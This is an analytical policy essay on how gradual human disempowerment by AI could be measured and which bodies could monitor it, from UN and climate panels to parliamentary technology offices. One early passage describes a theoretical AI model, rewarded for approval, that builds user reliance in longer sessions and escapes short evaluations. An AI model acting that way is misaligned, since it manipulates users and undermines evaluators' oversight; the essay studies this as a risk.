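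He then defines an index of disempowerment as the difference between what she could have achieved with no assistant and what she can expect now, judged by her original goals. The index adds the harm from where the advice has already led her to the guarantee she has lost, then subtracts a credit for helpful advice. Suppose she could have scored 70 alone and scores 90 with the assistant, but could guarantee only 50 if it turned against her. She has lost 20 points of guarantee and the credit is 40, so the index is −20, which means she is better off.

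Both parts of that result are true, and a monitor that published only the total would hide the part that matters for disempowerment. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had increased his agency in many ways, because he can now write apps and build simulations. He also writes down his own ideas before asking a model for any, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A fair measure would record both what people can do with AI and what they can still do without it.

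Oberman's results also show that short tests can miss an assistant's incentive to build reliance. He considers an assistant that earns a reward for approval in each round. In one worked example, its best strategy in a 15-round session is just to answer, but in a 16-round session it does better by building up reliance first. An agency evaluation that stopped after 15 rounds would find nothing wrong. A cap on the assistant's influence limits how much of her guarantee the user can lose, and wiping its memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither undoes the harm that earlier advice has caused.

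The model is purely theoretical. It leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan, such as a driver who guesses from the recommended turn that there is traffic ahead. It also leaves out changes in what people want, and it always compares a person with their original unaided self, though their skills may fade. The closest data, from the 1.5 million conversations in Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), don't show what users could still do without Claude.

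### Adding up unlike things

Oberman compares a wealthy person who can't leave home with a poor person who can travel freely. Each can do things that the other can't, so neither has more power overall unless somebody decides how much money and mobility are worth. The same difficulty arises when a monitor scores two countries out of 100 on people's influence over the economy, culture and government. If each country scores higher on a different measure, the monitor has to decide how much each measure counts before it can say where people have more influence overall.

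| | Economy | Culture | Government | Equal weights | Government counts for half | Economy counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Country B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Country A comes out level, behind or ahead depending on the weights. Price indices handle this problem well by weighting goods by household spending, so bread counts for more than candles. Nobody has an equivalent record of how much people value their influence over culture compared with their influence over government. A citizens' assembly could choose the weights, but a later assembly might choose differently, and the index would then change even if nothing in the country had.

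An average also lets a strong score make up for a very weak one. The United Nations changed the formula for its Human Development Index in 2010 partly for this reason, and now multiplies the components and takes a root. With that method, country A would score about 62 and country B 70. But choosing a formula requires a judgement about how bad it is to lose influence over government when wages are still high.

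A single ranking also gives governments something to lobby over. In 2021, the World Bank ended its Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. An outside law firm had reported that staff changed China's data after pressure from the bank's leadership, which improved China's ranking. Officials would have a similar motive to lobby for a better ranking if investors or voters paid attention to an index of human influence.

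Some comparisons need no weights. If all three scores fall, human influence has fallen however they are weighted, and Oberman's ordering of individuals works the same way. A monitor could publish the scores side by side and give its strongest warning when they all declined. It would also need a minimum for each score, or it would give no warning if the government score fell to 5 while the others held steady. Minimums are easier to agree on than weights because nobody has to decide how many points on culture make up for a point on government.

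RAND's approach avoids some of these difficulties by counting coalitions everywhere. However, an unweighted count would treat a committee that chooses office furniture like one that decides whether to go to war. It would also miss the trap that Hammer Co. was in. The boss of every hammer company is human and has full authority over her own firm until she automates it, so each decision has an all-human coalition, but the staff still lose their leverage. Coalition metrics can show who makes a decision, but a monitor would still need the labour share and household demand to show whether decision-makers have any reason to care about everyone else.

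### A dashboard and a duty to reply

A public website about gradual disempowerment, *Tracking AI Influence*, already tries to gather measures of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society in one place. It shows a few key indicators alongside a feed of recent news. The site runs from a GitHub account called joepstorm, names no organisation behind it and gives no schedule for updates. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. A volunteer can do useful work this way, but has no right to data that companies and ministries keep private, and no minister has to read the results.

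RAND's recommendations leave a similar gap. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, could treat coalition composition as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security. That would give the measure official standing, but the agency's AI guidance is voluntary, so a company could find that its coalitions no longer included any people and continue as before.

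In British monetary policy, a published figure can create a duty to respond. The Office for National Statistics measures inflation but has no power over interest rates. When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it.

A parliament could attach a similar duty to a few measures of delegation. For example, if the share of benefit claims that software decided without review rose by more than ten percentage points in a year, the responsible minister would have to explain the rise to parliament within 60 days. Nobody would have to agree on the point of no return first, because crossing the threshold would only require an explanation. A threshold set too low would lead to some unnecessary explanations.

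## Could a scientific assessment panel take it on?

A duty to explain a jump in delegation would bind the ministers of one country. For harms that cross borders, governments have often turned to a scientific assessment panel, a standing group of experts who review the evidence and report to governments periodically. Such a panel has no power to regulate, so it could only monitor gradual disempowerment. Older panels cover climate change, the ozone layer and biodiversity, where damage builds up from millions of small and mostly lawful acts. Since 2023, governments have also set up two bodies that assess AI.

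### From research to an agreed text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, has the most elaborate procedure. Its 195 member governments agree on an outline for each report and nominate scientists, and an elected bureau picks the authors. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the report. Outside experts comment on one draft, then both experts and governments comment on the next. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors had to respond to more than 78,000 comments.

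Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. Authors attend and can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support, but delegates can still take things out. In Berlin in 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although these stayed in the full report. The procedure is slow and sometimes ugly, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it at the next treaty negotiation.

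The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, works in much the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts an assessment cycle at six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES. Its author, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, describes the dilemma behind these arrangements, which is that the science loses credibility if governments interfere too much, but governments ignore the findings if they are not involved.

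Governments that belong to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, tell the ozone panels what to study. The experts then write the reports without line-by-line approval and are responsible for the text.

### What the three panels achieved

The IPCC assesses how much the planet has warmed, how much of the warming people caused, and what further emissions would do. Its reports informed the 1992 climate convention, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Emissions might have grown faster without the panel, and forecasts of warming under current policies have fallen since Paris, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the IPCC.

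IPBES assesses biodiversity, which is harder to measure. Its 2019 global assessment estimated that around a million species face extinction, and found that 14 of the 18 kinds of benefit it tracked, such as pollination and clean water, had declined since 1970. The assessment informed the 2022 Kunming-Montreal agreement, in which governments promised to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. Most governments missed the 2024 deadline for submitting new national plans.

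The ozone panels have the best record. In 1987 industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. These gases were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The panels reported in 1989 that halving their use would not be enough. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. In their 2022 assessment, the panels expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

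### Why ozone went better

Governments had agreed on what to count. The treaty gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage from a tonne of it with the damage from a tonne of a reference gas, CFC-11:

controlled amount = tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential, added up

CFC-12 scores 1.0 and CFC-113 scores 0.8. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 therefore had a controlled amount of 1,400, and a 50% cut meant reducing that to 700 with any mix it chose. Negotiators could debate the percentage without reopening what to measure.

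They also had a treaty through which governments could act on the reports. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol obliges governments to reassess their controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. Another article lets a two-thirds majority speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the new dates bind every member, including those that voted against. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. Unlike the boss of Hammer Co., a manufacturer that complied was therefore protected from rivals in countries that hadn't signed.

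The third advantage was that CFCs had substitutes. One of the panels, which includes industry engineers, reports use by use on whether refrigerator makers or electronics factories can switch. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. Some replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to restrict in 2016.

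The panels were not the only reason for the success on ozone. The treaty came before their first reports, a small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had alarmed the public. Three cases are also too few to separate the causes. But climate change has had an agreed quantity and a treaty for decades, while cheap alternatives to fossil fuels arrived only recently. This suggests that having substitutes mattered a lot.

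That is discouraging for a panel on gradual disempowerment. A refrigerator maker who gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators at a similar price. In the hammer trade, AI is the cheap substitute, and it replaces the staff. A panel could report that a bank should keep its loan officers, but it couldn't offer the bank a product that made keeping them profitable.

### The International AI Safety Report

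The International AI Safety Report came out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Over 30 governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but don't approve the text. Britain's science department, DSIT, published the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which makes the chair ultimately responsible for the contents and states that it does not represent the governments that supported it. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

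The report has moved closer to the subject. The 2025 edition covered six systemic risks, including job losses and market concentration, but had no chapter on human autonomy. The 2026 edition has only two chapters on systemic risks, one on labour markets and one on human autonomy.

On labour, the 2026 edition predicts that AI will automate many cognitive tasks and says economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. It finds no effect so far on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations. On autonomy, it discusses evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and that people tend to accept a system's output without checking it. One study behind this concern followed doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the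 examinations they did without it, down from 28% before.

These are real parts of the problem, but the autonomy chapter is about whether a person can still form and act on her own choices. By that standard, as in the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues, an applicant whom software keeps rejecting could still count as fully autonomous. The chapter on loss of control deals with AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. The 2025 edition described a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions and stop exercising real oversight. This is very close to gradual disempowerment, but the report then concentrated on the active kind.

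### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one report a year on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, plus shorter thematic briefs whenever the panel thinks them necessary. The reports must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The panel presents each one at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and others, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

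The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General recommended them from over 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Oweke points out that four members work mainly for American technology companies, although governments had widely agreed to protect the panel from the industry's influence.

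The panel has no dedicated budget. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund but lists no amounts.

That report appeared on 1 July 2026, about four months after the panel's first meeting. No chapter is about the loss of human influence, but the report discusses parts of the problem throughout. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while the labour share falls from around 60% towards zero. The panel also warns that countries that depend on wage taxes could lose revenue, and that a human reviewer at the end of a process doesn't automatically improve the result.

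The panel comes closest in its list of evidence gaps. It calls the route from individual conversations with AI to effects on whole societies "poorly understood", and says that existing evidence consists of snapshots without "the cumulative trajectory", which is what the gradual disempowerment claim is about.

Nothing in the mandate would stop the panel from taking the subject on. "Impacts" is a broad word, and the panel chooses the topics of its own briefs. Menna El-Assady, a panel member, says in *Putting humans at the centre* that the panel is looking at how to keep humans central to decision-making. At the launch of the report, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that without shared rules governments and people would have "less say" in how AI turns out, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). He was arguing for international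 rules rather than describing disempowerment, but the concerns overlap.

The resolution, however, confines the panel to non-military matters, so a panel report on human influence over the state would omit one of the oldest reasons governments have had to listen to citizens, which is their need for soldiers. The panel may only synthesise existing research, so it can't commission a count of unreviewed benefit decisions. Ressa also told reporters that the panel includes a finding only if it has broad scientific consensus. The panel is also meant to document disagreements, so it could include a contested forecast, but a cautious editor would probably cut it.

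### The five tests

| Test of ownership | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate names the problem | No, though it covers jobs and individual autonomy | No, but the wording could include it |
| Information | Published research; no right to demand data | The same |
| Staff and money for this work | None set aside | None set aside |
| Duty to report to someone who must respond | No legal duty to publish; nobody must respond | Must report every year; nobody must respond |
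| Power to act | None | None |

Neither the UN panel nor the AI Safety Report monitors gradual disempowerment today. The UN panel is closer to doing so, because it must publish every year and could choose to add the subject. The AI Safety Report probably has better staffing, since an institute with technical experts and an established budget runs its secretariat.

Information is the hardest test for either to pass, because companies and ministries hold the figures that matter. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that AI's economic and social effects will stay difficult to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access.

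### Would it work without an agreed quantity?

Human influence has no equivalent of the ozone-depleting potential, and any single index would depend on disputed weights. But the climate panel helped create the measure that negotiators used. Its 1995 report estimated that a tonne of methane warms the planet as much as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or 56 tonnes over 20 years. The choice between those periods depends on how much people care about the near future, which science can't settle. The governments at Kyoto chose 100 years, and countries could then add up their emissions of different gases.

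The IPCC also publishes guidelines on how a country should count its emissions, including standard factors for each fuel. This may be the more useful model. A panel on AI could define what it means for software to decide a benefit claim without review, so that figures from Denmark and Brazil were comparable. It would not need to combine those figures with the labour share or AI's share of music listening. The registers of government AI systems are a good place to start, because countries fill them in differently.

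Disputes over values could do more damage. Some people would be content with a society run well by benevolent AI systems, and some governments would rather nobody measured their citizens' influence. Under the IPCC's procedure, delegates from those governments would take part in approving the summary. The UN panel avoids this because its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but its independence was contentious. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and membership, which richer countries fiercely opposed.

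IPBES offers a way to handle such disagreement. Its 2022 assessment of how people value nature described more than 50 methods, from market prices to spiritual attachment, without declaring any one correct. Governments approved the summary. A panel could similarly set out what different people would count as a loss of influence and report the evidence for each definition.

### Speed and power

An IPCC-style cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow to track what AI models can do. Delegation to AI changes more slowly, and a yearly report would probably be frequent enough if its figures were current. The UN panel's first report shows how hard it is to keep them current. It relies on a 2025 estimate of the fall in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and the same economists updated that estimate in August 2026.

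Haste can also weaken the analysis. The panel contrasts the American fall with Danish data that show almost no effect, and treats the difference as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects jobs. That may be right, but the American figure is for 22-to-25-year-olds and the Danish study covered workers of all ages, so part of the gap could come from comparing different age groups. A longer review might have caught this. The thematic briefs will be produced even faster, and Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

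A panel can influence policy without the power to act. The ozone panels have never had that power, but governments used their reports because a treaty required governments to reassess the controls on a fixed schedule. The UN panel's reports, by contrast, go to a meeting that lasts up to two days and makes no rules. Political support is also uncertain. The resolution creating the panel passed by consensus, but when the General Assembly appointed the members six months later, the United States voted against the appointments. A duty to respond to a panel's reports may be easier to create within one country, where a parliament can bind its own ministers and has its own advisers.

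The panel's next annual report is due for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly can then reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which opens that September. Member states could explicitly include human influence in the mandate, ask governments to reply in writing to each report, or let the panel lapse.

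## Could future-generations commissioners or parliamentary technology offices take it on?

Some countries already employ people to study changes too slow to decide an election. A future-generations commissioner is a public official who speaks for people not yet born. A parliamentary technology office does technology assessment, which is expert analysis of a technology's likely effects on society, usually for members of parliament. Both look decades ahead and consider issues that span several ministries, so either might be well suited to monitoring gradual disempowerment.

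### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires 56 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards, to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the commissioner can advise these bodies, monitor their progress and carry out formal reviews. A body that receives a recommendation from a formal review must follow it or publish its reasons for doing something else. The commissioner cannot fine anyone or block a decision. The office has roughly 30 staff and a budget of under £2 million a year, and it answered 540 requests for advice in 2024–25.

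The best-known success of Wales's future-generations law came in June 2019, when the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a £1.6 billion motorway around Newport, although the project had already cost over £100 million and a public inquiry had backed it. The commissioner at the time had opposed the road. Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that her successor, Derek Walker, credits the 2015 Act. But Ken Skates, a minister in Drakeford's government, has since told the Welsh parliament that the cost was prohibitive. Drakeford's decision letter gave both reasons, and added that he would have refused on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. The Act therefore probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

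The commissioner has had less success lately. In October 2026 Walker warned a new government not to "take Wales backwards" on the same stretch of motorway. Ministers then ordered an 18-month study of road options, according to Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*. Two weeks later the Senedd passed a motion calling for a relief road, according to Groves's *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road*. In 2025 Walker had told BBC News that he was frustrated at progress, and auditors had yet to see "system-wide change" (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*).

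### Two commissioners who lost their offices

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, headed by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. Under the law that created it, *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14)* (2001), he could give opinions on bills and regulations in listed fields, including technology, the economy, education and health. His remit therefore fitted AI better than most AI regulators' remits do today. According to a World Future Council paper on the Knesset (2016), the commission could also propose bills.

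Shoham's leverage came mainly from being able to ask for enough time to prepare an opinion. If, for example, he had asked in mid-March for three weeks to study a budget that had to pass by 31 March, ministers could have negotiated with him or risked missing the deadline. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that this power amounted to an informal veto.

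The commission, whose task was to look past the next election, lasted one term, until 2006, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). The Knesset appointed no successor. Shoham later wrote that Knesset members had come to feel that the commission had too much power to interfere in their work. They also complained about the cost.

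Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He ran an independent office and investigated complaints from the public. According to the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a new law merged his office into the general human rights ombudsman's office from January 2012, which made him a deputy, and he resigned that year. The research project Converge reports in a poster that the staff shrank to four, and judges that the office had limited influence on new laws even when it was independent.

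The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights group and a strong critic of the government of the time, describes the takeover of the ombudsman system, of which the merger was part, as one of the first stages of "state capture". On that account, a better design would not have saved the future-generations office, because the government was weakening independent bodies generally.

The demoted post still had some effect. In 2018 parliament passed a bill letting people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. Gyula Bándi, by then the deputy ombudsman, had argued against it. The president sent the bill to the Constitutional Court, which struck it down, relying partly on the constitution's duty to future generations. The president shares the credit, but the constitutional clause gave Bándi, a deputy with a tiny staff, an argument that the court had to consider.

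### A committee made of politicians

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee has 17 members, all sitting politicians, and a very small secretariat. Once in each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on the future and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also chooses its own subjects and commissions technology assessments. In 2021 it took evidence from a language model, GPT-3.

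Few bills go through the committee, so its influence on any particular law is hard to trace. But its members also sit on other committees, where they can raise what they have learned. Walker has asked the Senedd to set up a committee like those in Finland and Lithuania, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

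The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. By the time it closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million, and had produced around 750 reports. Committee chairs requested most studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which ones went ahead.

In 1983, when employers were using lie detector results to help decide whom to hire, OTA reviewed the research and found little evidence that the machines worked for screening employees. Congress drew on that review when it passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants and staff.

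OTA also studied the spread of computers through office work in its 1985 report *Automation of America's Offices*, which covered clerical jobs, the quality of working life, home working, and automation inside government. A ministry of labour or a privacy regulator would have seen only part of this. The report shows that an advisory office can follow one technology through several sectors at once, as a monitor of gradual disempowerment would have to do.

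Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, having promised to cut Congress's own costs, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy target. Critics said that its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Some conservatives had distrusted it since 1984, when a paper it published dismissed the idea of a perfect shield against nuclear missiles, which President Reagan supported. Other Republicans, including Representative Amo Houghton, fought to save it, but Congress stopped its funding and it closed in September 1995. The 1972 law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it.

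GAO, Congress's audit office, took over part of the work. It began with a trial assessment of border biometrics in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

### The European offices

European parliaments run their technology offices in several ways, and the main difference is who picks the subjects.

| Office | Since | Who chooses the topics | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
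| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | 1989 | A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists | Small in-house team and visiting doctoral students |
| Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) | 1990 | The parliament's research committee | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract |
| European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) | 1987 | A panel of members from different committees | Mostly outside contractors |
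| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | Its own board | In-house researchers |

These offices rarely leave as clear a mark on a law as OTA did with lie detectors. They brief every party, and ministers who change a bill seldom say which briefing persuaded them. Their influence is easiest to see when someone requests a report to help draft a text. In 2017 the Rathenau Institute prepared a report on robots and human rights for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. The institute proposed a right to meaningful human contact, and the assembly then recommended that people in care should be able to choose contact with a person over a robot. Governments don't have to follow the assembly's recommendations, but this one, made five years before ChatGPT, directly addressed delegation to machines.

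In a study published in 2011, TAB worked through what would happen if a large part of Germany lost electricity for weeks. It followed the failure through telephones, water, food, hospitals and banks, and concluded that the authorities could not keep the population supplied beyond about the first week. TAB could apply the same method to AI by asking what a bank, a hospital and a benefits office could still do if their models were unavailable for a month. A single bank could run the shutdown test on its own lending, and a TAB study would extend it to several sectors.

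### What these bodies have published on AI

Walker's 2025 report to the Senedd asked the Welsh Government to set up a commission on AI's impact on public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure. In *Annex 1* (2026), ministers marked the recommendation "Not applicable", saying they already had an AI advisory group and ethical guidelines for public bodies. A new commission might well have overlapped with that group. But the guidelines cover responsible use, and an advisory group can be useful without counting how many decisions councils have handed over to AI.

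In November 2026 Walker called for a pause in approving AI data centres until Wales had national guidance. Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reports that 66% of people in a poll for the commissioner were concerned about the centres' use of water, energy and other resources. Walker's conditions covered those resources, jobs, the climate and a proper say for local people, but not the decisions that the AI in the centres would make. This is understandable, because a data centre needs planning permission, which objectors can oppose, whereas a housing officer can start accepting a model's rankings without any similar decision for them to contest.

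GAO has come closer. In April 2025 it assessed generative AI's environmental and human effects, and listed worker displacement and a lack of accountability among the risks. It warned that firm conclusions were difficult, partly because developers don't disclose key technical information. In September 2025 it published a short briefing on AI agents. POST published two briefings on AI in mental healthcare in January 2025. TAB had produced a paper on ChatGPT by April 2023, five months after its release, so such an office can work quickly when a committee asks.

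These papers cover parts of the problem, as the AI regulators and the scientific panels do. But technology offices and commissioners are free to consider those parts together, because no law confines them to employment, privacy or weapons.

### Who asks for the report?

Depending on requests has an advantage for parliamentary technology offices. A report nobody asked for can go unnoticed, but a committee that orders a study has a reason to read it, and some of its members may be drafting a bill.

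The disadvantage of waiting for requests is probably greater for gradual disempowerment. If American banks gradually stopped employing loan officers, the chair of the banking committee would have no crisis to investigate and no angry constituents, so an office that waits for requests might never look at the subject. The Rathenau Institute's board, the Finnish committee and the Welsh commissioner can all choose it without a request.

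A parliament could avoid the dilemma by passing a law that requires a report on delegation every parliamentary term. The office would then not need permission to investigate, and members would know when to expect the results. The requirement would also protect staff from the charge that they chose the subject for political reasons.

### Which bodies survived?

| Body | Could it obstruct politicians? | Outcome |
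|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | Yes, by taking time over bills | No successor after 2006 |
| Hungary's independent ombudsman | Somewhat, through investigations | Became a deputy in 2012 |
| Wales's commissioner | No | In place; Labour, which created it, lost power in 2026 |
| Finland's committee | No | Permanent since 2000 |
| OTA | No | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | No | Lost its status and state grant, and became a private foundation in 2012 |
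| POST | No | Permanent since 2001 |
| TAB | No | Parliament has renewed the contract since 1990 |

The two bodies with the most power to obstruct politicians lost their independence, while four of the six that could only advise still run much as before. Eight cases are too few to prove that having little power protects an institution, and Hungary's government would probably have moved against the ombudsman whatever its powers. OTA and the Danish board show that an advisory office can also close in an ordinary budget round.

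Being useful to individual politicians of every party seems to have helped these offices survive. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) started on charitable donations because the government would not pay for it, and Parliament took over the cost after members had found its short briefings useful. Finland's Committee for the Future is made up of members of parliament, who would have to vote to abolish it. A statute and a board balanced between the parties gave little protection to the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which lost its funding even though the statute is still on the books.

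Putting the work inside an older institution also helps it survive. Technology assessment survived in Washington because GAO does many other things that Congress needs. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, but Congress kept it level. However, the older institution can leave the new office with few staff and no independent voice, as in Hungary, where the office had a staff of four.

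### The five tests again

| Test of ownership | Welsh commissioner | GAO's technology team | Rathenau Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate names the problem | No, though it covers long-term well-being | No, though it covers any technology | No, though it covers technology's effects on society |
| Information | Public bodies only | Legal access to federal agencies' records; mostly voluntary for companies | Published research and interviews |
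| Staff and money for this work | None set aside | None set aside | Its board could assign some |
| Duty to report to someone who must respond | Every five years, and bodies must answer formal reviews | Reports to Congress; assessments offer options that nobody has to answer | Reports to parliament and the public; nobody must respond |
| Power to act | None | None | None |

The Welsh commissioner does best on the duty to report. Hutt (2025), the minister responsible, called the five-yearly report an "essential accountability mechanism", and her government answered the 46 recommendations addressed to it one by one. It rejected the advice on AI, but it did so publicly and gave reasons, so the next commissioner can quote its response. GAO has by far the strongest right to information, but only about the government's own use of AI.

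The Welsh commissioner could start on part of the problem without any change in the law. In a formal review, the commissioner could ask all 22 councils how many housing applications software had ranked or refused in a year without an official reading them, and each council would have to respond to any recommendations. With about 30 staff for 56 public bodies, the office could not do this often. It also has no power over private companies such as banks.

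The Act also requires Welsh ministers to set national indicators, and one of them is the share of people who feel able to influence decisions affecting their local area. That share is rising but still too low, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025). Because the indicator measures a feeling, it could keep rising while software took over the decisions. It also covers only local decisions, so a woman who had helped to stop a bypass might answer yes in the same week that a model rejected her for a job. Ministers could add a second indicator for the share of council decisions that no person reviewed, and the Chief Statistician, who reports on the indicators every year, could publish the two side by side.
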